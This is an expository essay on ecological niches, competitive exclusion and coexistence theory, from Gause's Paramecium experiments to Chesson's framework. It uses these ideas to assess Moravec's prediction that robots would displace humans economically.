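# Niche overlap and competitive exclusion as predictors of displacement

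## What is a niche, and why might sharing one decide who survives?

Competitive exclusion occurs when one population disappears from a place because another takes the resources the first one needs. Ecologists have used the idea for more than a century to explain why similar species often live in different places, and why a newcomer sometimes wipes out a native species. Some writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed it to predict what would happen to people once machines outdo them.

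In the late 1990s, Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that robots would displace people. Bill Joy (2000) quoted the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. It begins, "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," and gives one case as evidence. South America was once cut off from North America, and its mammals were marsupials, pouched animals like those of Australia today. After a land bridge rose at Panama, placental mammals from the north, with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems, eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec wrote that superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robotic industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach", and people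 who could not afford the necessities of life would die out. He allowed for "some breathing room", because governments could spend tax revenue on keeping people alive.

The passage makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that in nature, when a superior competitor arrives, the species already there nearly always disappears. The second is that market prices would produce the same result between people and machines, even though they don't eat the same food or breed in the same places. People might still be safe if Moravec was right about nature, for instance because they own the robots, and markets could ruin people even if most species in nature survive their competitors.

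The South American case supports the biological claim less well than the passage suggests. The land bridge joined the continents about 3 million years ago, according to *Historical biogeography of the Isthmus of Panama*, and animals crossed it in both directions. South America's older mammals were not all marsupials. They also included placentals, such as hoofed animals and xenarthrans, the group of sloths, anteaters and armadillos. The exchange took millions of years rather than a few thousand. It began roughly 10 million years ago, before the bridge was complete, and peaked during the Ice Age, as Courthouse News reported. Many South American mammals did die out in that period. But humans, who arrived more than 12,000 years ago, later killed most of the tropical American mammals heavier than 44 kilograms, and those killings are not evidence of competitive exclusion.

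The market claim assumes that people will have nothing left to sell. In *Progress in Robotics*, a review of Moravec's book, Case (2000) found this part the most convincing and agreed that most workers would probably become unemployable at any wage within forty years. Lost wages need not mean lost income, though. Moravec (1993) had already pointed out in *The Age of Robots* that a machine can replace a worker but not an owner, who keeps collecting profits until he or she sells. In the same essay, he proposed taxing robot companies to fund a pension, with the retirement age gradually falling towards birth. He also expected automated firms to move to cheap sites that people find too hot, dry or poisonous, and the most powerful machines to leave Earth. Moravec made the starkest version of the argument, but he also described ways for people and machines to live apart. In a synopsis of *Robot*,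 he still thought that machines could "displace us from existence", but this did not much alarm him because the machines would be humanity's "mind children".

### What ecologists mean by a niche

Whether a newcomer competes with a resident population depends on what each needs, and ecologists use the word niche to describe those needs. Joseph Grinnell, a zoologist at Berkeley, made the first serious use of the term in 1917, in a study of the California thrasher. The bird lives under dense chaparral shrubs, where its short wings are enough for brief flights and its drab brown plumage hides it from predators. *Ecological Theory and the Superfluous Niche* (Justus, 2019) explains that Grinnell saw a niche as a part of the environment that a species could occupy or leave vacant. He thought it "axiomatic" that no two species settled in the same fauna have exactly the same niche.

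In 1927, the English ecologist Charles Elton defined an animal's niche differently, as "its place in the biotic environment, its relations to food and enemies". He wrote that an ecologist who sees a badger should think of its place in the community, as a villager does on seeing the vicar. Such roles can be very broad. All the carnivores that hunt small mammals might fill a single niche, with owls filling it in a wood and kestrels in open grassland.

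Two bird species that crack seeds on the same island may well share a niche by Elton's definition, that of the seed-eater. Grinnell would have looked for some difference in the ground each one occupies and expected to find it. Whether the birds share a niche therefore depends on how finely one describes them. Justus concludes that the concept is too vague to support the theory that ecologists have built on it.

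Leibold and Frans, in *Re-revisiting the Niche Concept*, think ecologists have since solved the problem by treating the two older meanings as halves of one relationship. A species responds to its environment, which was Grinnell's interest, and also changes it, which was closer to Elton's. Polechova and Storch (2008), in *Ecological Niche*, likewise combine the two. In this sense, a niche consists of the conditions and resources a population needs to persist and the population's effects on them. For a seed-eating bird, that includes seeds of a size it can crack, a climate it can tolerate, and how much it reduces the seed supply.

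Leibold and Frans also insist that the claim that species with the same niche cannot coexist is a hypothesis, not part of the definition of a niche. This matters for testing the claim because two species always differ in some way, and a biologist who searches long enough will find a difference. If every such difference counted, after the fact, as the reason both species survive, no observation could count against the hypothesis.

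### What a species could use and what it gets to use

Hutchinson (1957), in *Concluding Remarks*, defined the niche geometrically. One of the paper's cases involves the small ground finch and the medium ground finch of the Galápagos Islands, which both eat seeds. The range of seed sizes on which the small finch can survive and breed can be drawn as a stretch of a line. A second axis at right angles, say for temperature, turns the stretch into an area, and a third turns it into a volume. Including all *n* factors that matter to the bird produces an "*n*-dimensional hypervolume", in which every point represents a set of conditions that would let the species persist indefinitely. Hutchinson called this the fundamental niche.

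A rival can shrink it. Write N₁ and N₂ for the fundamental niches of two species. The realised niche of species 1, meaning what it keeps when species 2 is present, has two parts:

realised niche of species 1 = (N₁ outside N₂) + (the part of the overlap where species 1 wins)

In an invented example, suppose the small finch can live on seeds 1 to 5 millimetres across and the medium finch on seeds of 3 to 9 millimetres. Their fundamental niches overlap between 3 and 5 millimetres. Suppose also that the medium finch wins wherever both could live. The small finch then keeps the seeds of 1 to 3 millimetres, which the medium finch cannot use. Ecologists call this part of its niche a refuge. On an island with seeds of every size, both birds persist. On an island where all the seeds measure 3 to 5 millimetres, the small finch has no refuge and disappears. The fundamental niches overlap by the same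 amount on both islands, but the outcomes differ because the available seeds differ.

The small finch is in more danger if the medium finch also eats every kind of seed it eats. If the medium finch is the better competitor for all of those seeds, it alone survives. Hutchinson's scheme allows both to stay if the small finch is the better competitor for some of them and the island has enough of those.

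Field observers see only realised niches, which makes overlap hard to judge. If a survey finds the small finch eating small seeds and the medium finch eating large ones, the birds may need different food and have no effect on each other. Or, as Leibold and Frans point out for species spread along any gradient, the two may prefer nearly the same thing, with the stronger one keeping the other out. Both situations produce the same pattern, and telling them apart usually takes an experiment, such as removing one of the species.

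### Competition and other ways to lose ground

Two species that share a food compete for it only if it is a limiting resource, one whose scarcity holds down a population's growth. In a wet year, the island may produce more seeds than all its finches can eat, and each species then does as well as it would alone. In a drought, seeds run short, and whatever one species eats leaves less than the other needs. The finches also breathe the same oxygen, but they don't compete for it because it never runs short. The niche overlap that affects survival is therefore the degree to which the same resources or other factors limit both populations. Counting everything that both species use would overstate it.

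Competition takes two forms. In exploitation, one population uses up a resource before the other can get it. The finches need never meet; one could feed at dawn and the other at dusk, from the same dwindling supply. In interference, individuals block each other directly, as when one finch drives another away from a bush. The superior competitor under exploitation is the bird that can live on the smallest supply of seeds, but under interference it is the better fighter, which may be the less efficient feeder.

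Populations also decline for reasons unrelated to shared resources. A hawk can eliminate an island's finches by eating them, without competing for their seeds. A newly arrived bird may carry a disease to which the residents have no resistance. Comparing the island before and after would not distinguish these cases from competition, because in each one a newcomer arrived and a native vanished. Hutchinson conceded that it is extremely difficult to identify competition as a process actually going on in nature, and he regarded this as a serious objection to the exclusion principle.

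Displacement is a population's loss of some or all of its range to another population, by any mechanism. Competitive exclusion is the narrower case in which competition eliminates a population from a particular place. A species is extinct only when its last member anywhere has died. If competition eliminates a finch species from one island but the species still thrives on the next, it has been excluded from the first island but is not extinct.

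A species can be excluded from a habitat without going extinct, as two freshwater shrimps of the British Isles show. *Gammarus pulex* is the common species in England and most of mainland Scotland, while *Gammarus deubeni* lives in Ireland, in Cornwall and on most of the Scottish islands. *G. pulex* can multiply two or three times as fast, and Hutchinson, drawing on field studies by the biologist H. B. N. Hynes, inferred that it must replace *G. deubeni* in any stable, confined body of fresh water that suits both. But *G. deubeni* tolerates more salt, so it survives in brackish water, where *G. pulex* cannot live, even though it has met a superior competitor by Moravec's standard. Hutchinson thought this case about as clear as one could want, but Hynes could not explain why *G. deubeni* is missing from some suitable waters that neither species inhabits.

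In these terms, Moravec's robots exclude people by exploitation. They need not attack anyone, because their demand for matter, energy and space would put those resources out of people's reach. People would go extinct everywhere, as predicted, only if the robots were superior competitors, the same resources limited both robots and people, and people had no refuge, such as a place the robots left alone or an income protected by law. How well does niche overlap predict that one population will displace another, and what does that imply for people and AI?

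## Why must one of two species on a single resource disappear?

Niche overlap should predict displacement best when the overlap is total, with two species living in the same place on the same limiting resource. Such simple cases are rare in ponds and on islands. Georgy Gause, a young biologist at the University of Moscow, created one in the laboratory in the early 1930s using *Paramecium*, a genus of single-celled freshwater organisms that eat bacteria. He reasoned that related species may live side by side in nature because a species that loses in one niche can win in another. In a test tube, he could confine them to a single niche.

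### Gause's test tubes

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause described tubes that each held 5 cubic centimetres of a salt solution, in which bacteria could survive but not multiply. He started each tube with 20 individuals of one species or 20 of each of two species. Every day he stirred the tube, took out a tenth of the liquid, counted the individuals in it and threw it away. He then replaced the rest of the old liquid with fresh solution containing a fixed dose of bacteria as food. The food supply therefore stayed the same throughout the 25-day experiment.

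Gause compared the total volumes of *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* instead of their numbers, because *P. aurelia* is about two-fifths the size of *P. caudatum*. Each species multiplied quickly and then levelled off when grown alone. When they were grown together, both increased for about eight days, until they were using all the food. After that, *P. caudatum* declined and *P. aurelia* replaced it.

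To find out why, Gause repeated the experiment with less food and with water that suited *Paramecium* better. Grown separately, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* at 64. When he doubled the bacteria, both levels roughly doubled, to 195 and 137, which showed that food was limiting both populations. In the mixed tubes, the two species had taken up all the food by the fifth day, with *P. aurelia* at about 65 units and *P. caudatum* at about 25. After that, either species could grow only if the other declined, and *P. caudatum* declined until it disappeared.

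Gause attributed this second stage to his own daily sampling, which removed a tenth of each population and so freed some food. *P. aurelia* had a maximum growth rate of 1.12 per day, compared with 0.79 for *P. caudatum*, so each day it made up its losses sooner and took a little of the food that *P. caudatum* had been eating.

Other conditions could have reversed the result, so Moravec's "superior competitors" are superior only in a particular environment. The bacterium that Gause supplied as food gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth of a mixed population*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found that without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* grew faster, while *P. aurelia* better tolerated the waste that *Paramecium* itself produces. *P. caudatum* therefore had the advantage where success depended on eating quickly, and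 *P. aurelia* where it depended on surviving in fouled water.

In *The Principles of Biocoenology* (1936), Gause reported that a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, formed a stable mixture with *P. aurelia* instead of one eliminating the other. Both could live anywhere in the tube, but *P. aurelia* ate more of the bacteria floating near the top, and *P. bursaria* ate more of the yeast that settled on the bottom. After a disturbance, the mixture usually returned to the same proportions, though from some starting points sensitivity to waste products prevented this. Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* shows that *P. caudatum*, which lost to *P. aurelia*, also survived alongside *P. bursaria*. Gause concluded that one species completely displaces another only when both occupy the same niche.

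The explanation based on yeast is less secure than the coexistence. Pritchard, Porter and Montagnes (2016), in *Did Gause Have a Yeast Infection?*, offered *P. aurelia* eight kinds of yeast and found that it swallowed them but could not grow on them. *P. caudatum* could not grow on yeast either. They concluded that bacteria must have contaminated the cultures Gause used to study *P. aurelia* as a predator of yeast, and fed the *Paramecium*. If bacteria also grew among the yeast in the competition tubes, *P. bursaria* may have survived by feeding in a different place, or in some other way, rather than by eating a different food.

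### When can a rare species get in?

Gause was testing equations that Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician, and Vito Volterra, an Italian one, had derived independently. For two species, the Lotka–Volterra competition equations are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are their rates of change over time, *t*. Each *r* is the growth rate per individual when nothing is scarce. Each *K* is a carrying capacity, the population size a species reaches when alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, measured in individuals of species 1, and α₂₁ is the effect of one individual of species 1 on species 2, measured in individuals of species 2. If one large finch eats as many seeds as two small ones, the coefficient for the large species'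 effect on the small species is 2. The square brackets give the fraction of the habitat's capacity that is still free, and growth stops when that fraction reaches zero.

To see whether species 2 can establish itself, suppose that species 1 already stands at its carrying capacity and that only a few individuals of species 2 arrive. N₁ then equals K₁, and N₂ is close enough to zero to ignore inside the brackets. Dividing the second equation by N₂ gives the growth rate per individual of the newcomer, which ecologists call its invasion growth rate:

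invasion growth rate of species 2 = r₂ × (1 − α₂₁K₁/K₂)

This is positive only when K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁. In words, species 2 can invade if the habitat could support more of its members than the residents already displace. By the same reasoning, species 1 can invade when K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂. Apart from exact ties, the two tests allow four outcomes:

| Can species 1 invade? | Can species 2 invade? | Outcome |
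|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
| No | Yes | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| No | No | The species with the head start excludes the other |

Now suppose that the two species overlap completely, so that each individual takes as much from the other species as from its own. Both competition coefficients are then 1. Let the carrying capacities K₁ and K₂ be 100 and 95. Because K₁ is greater than K₂, species 1 can invade a population of species 2, but species 2 can't invade a population of species 1. Species 1 therefore excludes species 2, even though its carrying capacity is only about 5% higher.

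Even a slightly better competitor eventually takes over the whole habitat. Species 1 keeps increasing until the habitat holds 100 individuals in total, but species 2 shrinks whenever the total is above 95. If r₂ is 0.5 per day, the last of species 2 declines by about 2.6% a day, halving every 26 days. The growth rates affect how long this takes, but not which species survives.

By this test, neither species had an advantage in Gause's own tubes. He calculated his competition coefficients from how much food each species needed per unit of volume, and put the effect of *P. aurelia* on *P. caudatum* at 0.61. Multiplying that by the 105 units that *P. aurelia* reached alone gives 64, the carrying capacity of *P. caudatum*. The daily sampling gave *P. aurelia* the advantage. A population that loses a tenth of its members each day must grow by about a tenth to stay level. *P. aurelia* had a higher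 growth rate, so it could do that with only 9% of the tube's capacity free, whereas *P. caudatum* needed about 13%. *P. aurelia* therefore kept growing until too little capacity was free for *P. caudatum* to replace its losses.

### Why the slower grower can win

The Lotka–Volterra equations treat carrying capacities and competition coefficients as given, without saying what the organisms are competing for. In 1982, the American ecologist David Tilman published a theory that begins with the resource. Let *R* be the amount of it available. A population's growth rate per individual is then:

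growth rate = μR/(k + R) − m

The first term, the birth rate, rises with the food supply but levels off, because an animal with plenty of food can't eat or breed any faster. The maximum birth rate is μ, and *k* is the resource level at which the birth rate is half of μ. A species with a low *k* makes good use of scarce food. The loss rate, *m*, covers deaths and anything else that removes individuals, such as Gause's sampling.

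The population stays level when births equal losses, so μR = m(k + R). Collecting the terms in *R* gives R(μ − m) = mk, and therefore:

R* = mk/(μ − m)

R* is the lowest resource level at which a population can sustain itself. Above that level, the population grows and eats more, which reduces the resource. A species living alone therefore draws the resource down to its own R*. A second species with a higher R* cannot get enough food at that level, so it declines until it disappears.

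Compare a thrifty species (μ = 1.0, k = 2) with a fast one (μ = 1.5, k = 6), both with a loss rate of 0.2. The thrifty species has an R* of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The fast one has an R* of 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92. Their growth rates at three resource levels are:

| Resource level | Thrifty species | Fast species |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.71 | +0.95 |
| 0.92 | +0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.08 |

The fast species leads in the first few days, while food is plentiful, but it stops growing once the resource falls to 0.92. The thrifty species can still grow at that level, and it lowers the resource to 0.5, so the fast species declines and disappears.

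Heavier losses can reverse the result. If the loss rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the thrifty species needs a resource level of 8 and the fast one only about 6.9, so the fast species wins. Frequent deaths leave more food uneaten and favour whichever species can replace its dead quickly. In Gause's tubes, too, the species that multiplied faster won.

Ecologists can measure R* before two species compete, unlike a carrying capacity in a mixed population. They grow each species alone, record how far it depletes the resource, and predict that the species that leaves less will win. Researchers have run most of these tests on plankton, the small organisms that drift in water. In many of the tests, the species with the lowest R* took over, or species survived together when different resources limited their growth.

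*P. bursaria* carries green algae inside its cell that supply it with sugars. In *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, researchers grew *P. bursaria* with and without its algae, alongside one of two other single-celled species that eat the same bacteria. *P. bursaria* coexisted with its competitor when it had its algae, but without them one species excluded the other. Both results matched predictions from R* values measured in single-species cultures. However, changes in one competitor's numbers suggested that *P. bursaria* was also releasing chemicals that affected it, and a theory based only on food leaves out such effects.

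Ecologists have run fewer tests on larger organisms, partly because it is hard to make only one resource scarce. Some plant experiments have supported the R* rule, while others have supported a rival theory in which traits such as rapid growth and large size decide the winner. The R* rule assumes that individuals take resources in proportion to their size, but a tall plant that shades its neighbours takes more than its share of the light, so a neighbour that could survive on less light may still lose.

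### Can the principle be wrong?

Gause never stated the rule that many ecologists call Gause's principle. Grinnell came closer in 1904, when he wrote of two species with similar food habits that "One will crowd out the other." Garrett Hardin (1960) gave the idea its usual name and best-known wording in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He admitted that all four words were ambiguous, and said he chose them partly for that reason, because ecologists did not yet know the principle's exact limits.

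Hardin's rough explanation was that if two populations don't interbreed, have the same niche and live in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, the faster one will eventually replace the slower one completely. He added that in practice ecologists drop the condition about growth rates, because they assume that no two real things are ever exactly equal and so one species must always have some advantage.

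The principle is hard to test because biologists can always find some difference between two species that coexist. Three British zoologists, Gilbert, Reynoldson and Hobart, warned in 1952 of "a danger of a circular process". Simha (2022) notes that the principle requires ecologists to find a difference between coexisting species in every case. *Competitive Exclusion*, a reply published in *Science* in August 1960, saw little justification for believing the principle as usually stated and warned that such a "trite maxim" could lead biologists to neglect important evidence.

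Hardin accepted that the reasoning was circular when applied to a single case. Facts could neither prove nor disprove the principle, he wrote, because its truth was a matter of theory. He compared it to Newton's first law, by which a body keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it. Nobody has ever seen a body free of all forces, since gravity reaches everywhere. When physicists see a curved path, they infer a force. Scientists test the law only together with the rest of mechanics, and Hardin thought ecologists should treat exclusion the same way.

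The comparison helps only if the rest of the theory makes predictions that could fail. Newton's law of gravity gives the size of the force, so a planet that strayed from its predicted path would challenge the theory. Hardin offered few such predictions in 1960, because the answers he listed covered almost every possible outcome. He wrote that an ecologist asked what would happen when two species met could say that A would eliminate B, that B would eliminate A, or that the two were or would become ecologically different.

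Experimenters could not always predict which species would survive. For more than a decade, the American ecologist Thomas Park and his collaborators kept two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species died out every time, but under some conditions the survivor varied between trials, even when the researchers held those conditions as constant as they could.

Tilman's theory partly answers the objection. If two species compete for a single resource and an ecologist has measured R* for each, the theory predicts which one will disappear. If that species survives, something in the theory or its application must be wrong, and the ecologist can explain the survival only by finding a difference between the species that would let the predicted loser grow when it is rare.

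### What the theorem assumes

Stated this way, competitive exclusion is a theorem. It must occur if the environment is constant, the populations are well mixed, a single factor is limiting and enough time passes. Whether the theorem applies to a real case depends on whether those assumptions hold.

In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem*, Stevenson (2022) relaxed the first of these in a computer simulation. Simulated animals searched for food on a 50-by-50 grid, and the two species in each run differed only in how readily they reproduced. In an unchanging environment, the faster breeder eliminated the slower one in every run, after an average of 654 generations for one pair of species and 1,223 for another. Stevenson then added summers and winters. The slow breeders stored more food for the winter, and the fast breeders recovered more quickly afterwards. Both species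 could then persist, but only within a narrow range of season lengths and breeding rates. Hutchinson had proposed a similar explanation for the paradox of the plankton, the puzzle of how many plankton species can share a few nutrients in the same lake.

In a well-mixed environment, every individual faces the same conditions and draws on the same supply. Gause stirred his tubes before each count, but even in so small a space *P. bursaria* could use the bottom more than its rivals did. In a forest or an ocean, a weaker competitor may survive because the stronger one hasn't reached it.

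The assumption of one limiting factor is easy to break without noticing. Before his work with *Paramecium*, Gause grew two species of yeast together in tubes where the alcohol they produced, not a shortage of sugar, stopped their growth. He estimated the competition coefficients from the growth curves and, separately, from how much alcohol each species made. With some air in the tubes, both methods gave 1.25 for the effect of the second species on the first. Without air, the growth curves gave 3.15 and the alcohol measurements gave 2.19, which suggested to Gause that other waste products were also slowing growth. Two species can coexist when there are two limiting factors. For example, if one species of plankton runs short of nitrogen first and another runs short of phosphorus first, each limits its own growth more than the other's.

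Exclusion can also take so long that nobody would see it. Hardin illustrated the principle with a bank that pays one depositor 2% interest and another 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each account. The second depositor eventually owns everything. But if the two start with equal sums and the bank pays interest once a year, the second needs about 47,000 years to become a hundred times richer than the first. Over such a period the climate can change many times, and the advantage may pass to the other species long before either one disappears.

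## How much overlap can two species have and still coexist?

Complete overlap is rare outside the laboratory. Most related species that live in the same place share some resources but not others, as the small and medium ground finches do with seeds. If complete overlap leads to exclusion and no overlap is harmless, there might be a threshold of overlap above which two species cannot coexist. Ecologists spent much of the 1960s and 1970s looking for this threshold.

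### A minimum spacing

Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins, two American ecologists, proposed a threshold in 1967 and named it limiting similarity. They arranged resources along an axis, such as seeds from small to large, and gave each species a bell-shaped curve showing how heavily it uses each size. Let *w* be the width of the curve (its standard deviation) and *d* the distance between the peaks of two species' curves. If both curves have the same width, the competition coefficient is the same in both directions:

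α = exp(−d²/4w²)

Here exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The formula comes from multiplying the heights of the two curves at each seed size, adding up the results, and dividing by the same sum for two individuals of one species. It equals 1 when the peaks coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart:

| Distance between peaks | Competition coefficient (α) |
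|---|---|
| 0.5*w* | 0.94 |
| 1*w* | 0.78 |
| 2*w* | 0.37 |

Two species with equal carrying capacities can coexist at any of these distances, because α is below 1 and each can therefore invade the other. MacArthur and Levins found their limit by adding a third species halfway between the two. Suppose that all three have the same carrying capacity, *K*, and that the middle species is at distance *d* from each neighbour. The outer species are then 2*d* apart. Doubling the distance quadruples its square, so the coefficient between them is α⁴, and each settles at K/(1 + α⁴) individuals. The middle species can invade only if its two neighbours together take up less than its whole carrying capacity:

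2α/(1 + α⁴) < 1

This holds when α is below about 0.54, or when *d* is more than about 1.56*w*. If each finch's curve is 1 millimetre wide, three species whose favourite seeds differ by 1.6 millimetres can coexist. At a spacing of 1.5 millimetres, the outer two keep the middle one out.

### Why ecologists gave up on a fixed limit

Hutchinson had already suggested a number in 1959, after comparing the beaks of related birds, and the skulls of related mammals, that live in the same places. The beak or skull of the larger species in a pair was 1.1 to 1.4 times the size of the smaller one's, averaging about 1.3. He tentatively offered this ratio as an indication of how different two species must be to occupy separate niches at the same level of a food web.

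The water bugs in the same paper fit the ratio poorly. *Corixa punctata* is about 1.16 times as long as *Corixa macrocephala* and 1.46 times as long as *Corixa affinis*. Both smaller species sometimes share ponds with *C. punctata* but never with each other, although *C. macrocephala* is about 1.26 times as long as *C. affinis*. The pair closest to Hutchinson's ratio therefore never shares ponds, while a pair much closer in size does. Hutchinson recognised that the species differ in more than size, since *C. macrocephala* prefers deeper water and *C. affinis* tolerates more salt. In 1977 the ecologists Henry Horn and Robert May pointed out that sets of recorders, frying pans and children's bicycles also increase in size by a factor of about 1.3, so the ratio can't by itself be evidence of competition.

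The theoretical limit of 1.56*w* failed for another reason. Abrams and Rueffler (2009), in *Coexistence and limiting similarity of consumer species competing for a linear array*, recount how May and another theorist, Joan Roughgarden, showed in 1974 that it depended on giving all three species the same carrying capacity. A middle species with a higher carrying capacity can fit into a narrower gap. If its carrying capacity is too high, however, it eliminates its neighbours. With outer species that each have a carrying capacity of 100, the equations allow all three to persist in these ranges:

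| Distance between neighbours | Carrying capacities of the middle species that let all three persist |
|---|---|
| 0.5*w* | 105.6 to 106.4 |
| 1*w* | 114 to 128 |
| 2*w* | 72 to 272 |

Coexistence is possible at any spacing. But when neighbouring species are half a niche width apart, the middle species needs a carrying capacity about 6% above its neighbours', and a change of less than 1% in either direction can eliminate one of the species. At a spacing of two niche widths, the middle species' carrying capacity could more than triple without eliminating any of them.

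In 1972, May and MacArthur tried to restore a firm limit by accounting for random changes in the environment. According to Abrams and Rueffler, later work showed that their result came from an unjustified approximation. In 1983, Peter Abrams, a theoretical ecologist, proposed redefining "limiting similarity" to describe how the range of conditions that allow coexistence changes as species become more alike. That range usually shrinks, as in the table.

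In a model by Abrams and Rueffler, moving two competitors further apart could make it harder for a species between them to survive. The outer species were so efficient that they could live on 5% of the food intake that an untouched habitat would give them. Such species can eat some foods to extinction, which the Lotka–Volterra equations cannot represent. When the peaks of their food-use curves were between 0.57 and 0.65 of a curve's full range apart, the two species wiped out every food that a species exactly halfway between them could use, so no such species could survive, however efficient it was. If the outer species were closer together, they destroyed a shorter stretch of foods, and the middle species could live on what remained at either end. If they were further apart, some food survived in the middle. The effect depended on the outer species being highly efficient. When they needed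 20% of the maximum intake, some middle species could survive at every spacing.

In *Limiting similarity revisited*, Szabó and Meszéna (2006) simulated a habitat full of competing species to see which would survive. Each simulation began with 1,001 species spaced evenly along an axis, and competition between them declined with distance according to a bell-shaped curve. Roughgarden had shown that an unlimited number of species can coexist if carrying capacity also follows a bell-shaped curve along the axis, and in that case all 1,001 survived. When carrying capacity was instead constant within a certain range and zero outside it, most species disappeared, and the survivors were on average about 2.6*w* apart.

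The elimination started at the edges. A species at the end of the range has competitors on only one side, so it becomes abundant and eliminates its near neighbours. The empty stretch benefits the next species along, which eliminates its own neighbours in turn. When Szabó and Meszéna gave carrying capacity an irregular, jagged shape, which they thought more natural, the average gaps were between about 2.7*w* and 3.7*w*. They concluded that limiting similarity is a good rule of thumb with exceptions. One exception is the case in which all the species coexist, but an arbitrarily small change in the carrying capacities can destroy that coexistence.

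In 2006 Marten Scheffer and Egbert van Nes simulated competing species and got a result that neither side of the argument had expected. The species gathered into clusters, each containing many very similar species, with empty gaps between the clusters. In such a community, a species that closely resembles an established competitor can be better off than one that differs from it moderately and falls into a gap. *Species competition* (Hernández-García, López and colleagues, 2009) reports that the original clusters were long-lived but temporary, and that the results were very sensitive to details of the computation. The clusters became permanent when Scheffer and van Nes added predation that fell mainly on abundant species, so that each species limited its own growth more strongly.

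Much depends on the shape of the curve describing how competition declines as species become less similar. Pigolotti, Lopez and colleagues (2008), in *How Gaussian competition leads to lumpy or uniform species distributions*, emphasise that this shape determines whether the surviving species spread out evenly or form clusters. If the curve has a sharp peak, a species only slightly different from its neighbour escapes a good deal of competition, so species can pack closely together. If the curve has a broad, flat top, individuals compete almost as strongly with similar species as with their own, and only widely spaced species survive.

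Some observations are consistent with clustering, which the review *Freshwater phytoplankton diversity* describes as characteristic of the plant-like plankton of lakes. *The Evolution of Functionally Redundant Species; Evidence from Beetles* explains that nearly equivalent species may exclude one another so slowly that other processes can cancel the effect. It also acknowledges that near-equivalence is hard to prove, because two species may differ in some unnoticed way.

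### Measuring overlap by its effects

All these models calculate competition from what species eat or where they live, and field ecologists have often done the same. If two finches take 90% of their food from the same kinds of seeds, an ecologist might simply set their competition coefficient at 0.9. MacArthur's later work shows how to calculate the coefficient when species use several separate resources. For each resource, one multiplies the rates at which the two species take it and weights the product by the resource's value. The coefficient is the sum of these products divided by the same sum for a species competing with its own kind. If the small finch takes small, medium and large seeds at rates of 2, 1 and 0, the medium finch takes them at 0, 1 and 2, and all seeds are equally valuable, then they share only the medium seeds and their overlap is 1/5, or 0.2.

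The calculation assumes that the birds eat enough to make seeds scarce. It would therefore overstate competition in a wet year, or on an island where hawks kept finch numbers too low to deplete the seeds. Diet overlap can also understate competition. During a drought, each finch may fall back on the seeds it handles best, so an observer would record little shared food when competition was most severe.

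A more reliable approach is to measure what the rival does to a population's growth. *Competition contributes to both warm and cool range edges* uses a quantity called sensitivity to competition:

sensitivity = 1 − (growth rate when invading an established rival ÷ growth rate without the rival)

Sensitivity is the proportion by which an established competitor reduces a rare species' growth rate. If a few small finches would increase by 10% a year on an empty island but by only 4% on an island full of medium finches, their invasion growth rate is 4% and their sensitivity is 0.6. If hawks keep seeds plentiful by eating finches, and the small finches grow at 10% on both islands, their sensitivity is zero, even if the two species have the same diet. A sensitivity above 1 means that the small finches decline when they are rare.

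This method can be laborious, because an ecologist has to establish each species and then introduce the other at low numbers, or use a model to estimate what would happen. But it includes every way one species limits the other, from competing for food to fighting, while a comparison of diets includes only what the observer recorded.

### Chesson's condition

Overlap alone does not determine which species survives. According to Carmel (2017), exclusion requires that the species' niches overlap and that one species be the better competitor. Debates about competitive exclusion often use the word "competitor" to cover both of these separate conditions. The ecologist Peter Chesson combined them in a framework now known as modern coexistence theory. Its main result for two species follows from the invasion tests in the Lotka–Volterra model.

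Species 1 can invade when K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂, and species 2 can invade when K₂ is greater than α₂₁K₁. Dividing the first condition by K₂, and rearranging the second, puts both in one line:

α₁₂ < K₁/K₂ < 1/α₂₁

Both species persist if both parts hold. Now multiply all three terms by √(α₂₁/α₁₂). The line becomes:

√(α₁₂α₂₁) < (K₁/K₂) × √(α₂₁/α₁₂) < 1/√(α₁₂α₂₁)

The term on the left is the niche overlap, ρ. It is an average (the geometric mean) of the two competition coefficients, so it measures how strongly the species limit each other compared with how strongly they limit themselves. The niche difference is 1 − ρ. The term in the middle is the fitness ratio, written κ₁/κ₂. It exceeds 1 when species 1 has the overall advantage, either because the habitat supports more of its members or because it harms species 2 more than species 2 harms it. Chesson's condition for coexistence is therefore:

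ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

When the competition coefficients are equal in both directions, ρ is simply α, and the fitness ratio is K₁/K₂. In the earlier example, species with carrying capacities of 100 and 95 overlapped completely and species 1 excluded species 2. Suppose instead that α is 0.6 both ways. The fitness ratio may then lie anywhere between 0.6 and about 1.67. The actual ratio is 100/95, or 1.05, so both species survive. Their population sizes come from setting both growth rates to zero:

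N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂)/(1 − α²) = (100 − 57)/0.64 ≈ 67

N₂ = (K₂ − αK₁)/(1 − α²) = (95 − 60)/0.64 ≈ 55

If species 2 has a carrying capacity of 50, the fitness ratio is 2 and it disappears. A full population of species 1 takes up the equivalent of 60 places for species 2, but the habitat has only 50. The overlap is 0.6 in both cases. Badali and Zilman (2019), in *Effects of niche overlap on co-existence, fixation and invasion in a population*, use the same equations, and applying their formula to some values in between shows how species 2 declines before it is lost:

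| K₂ | Fitness ratio | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
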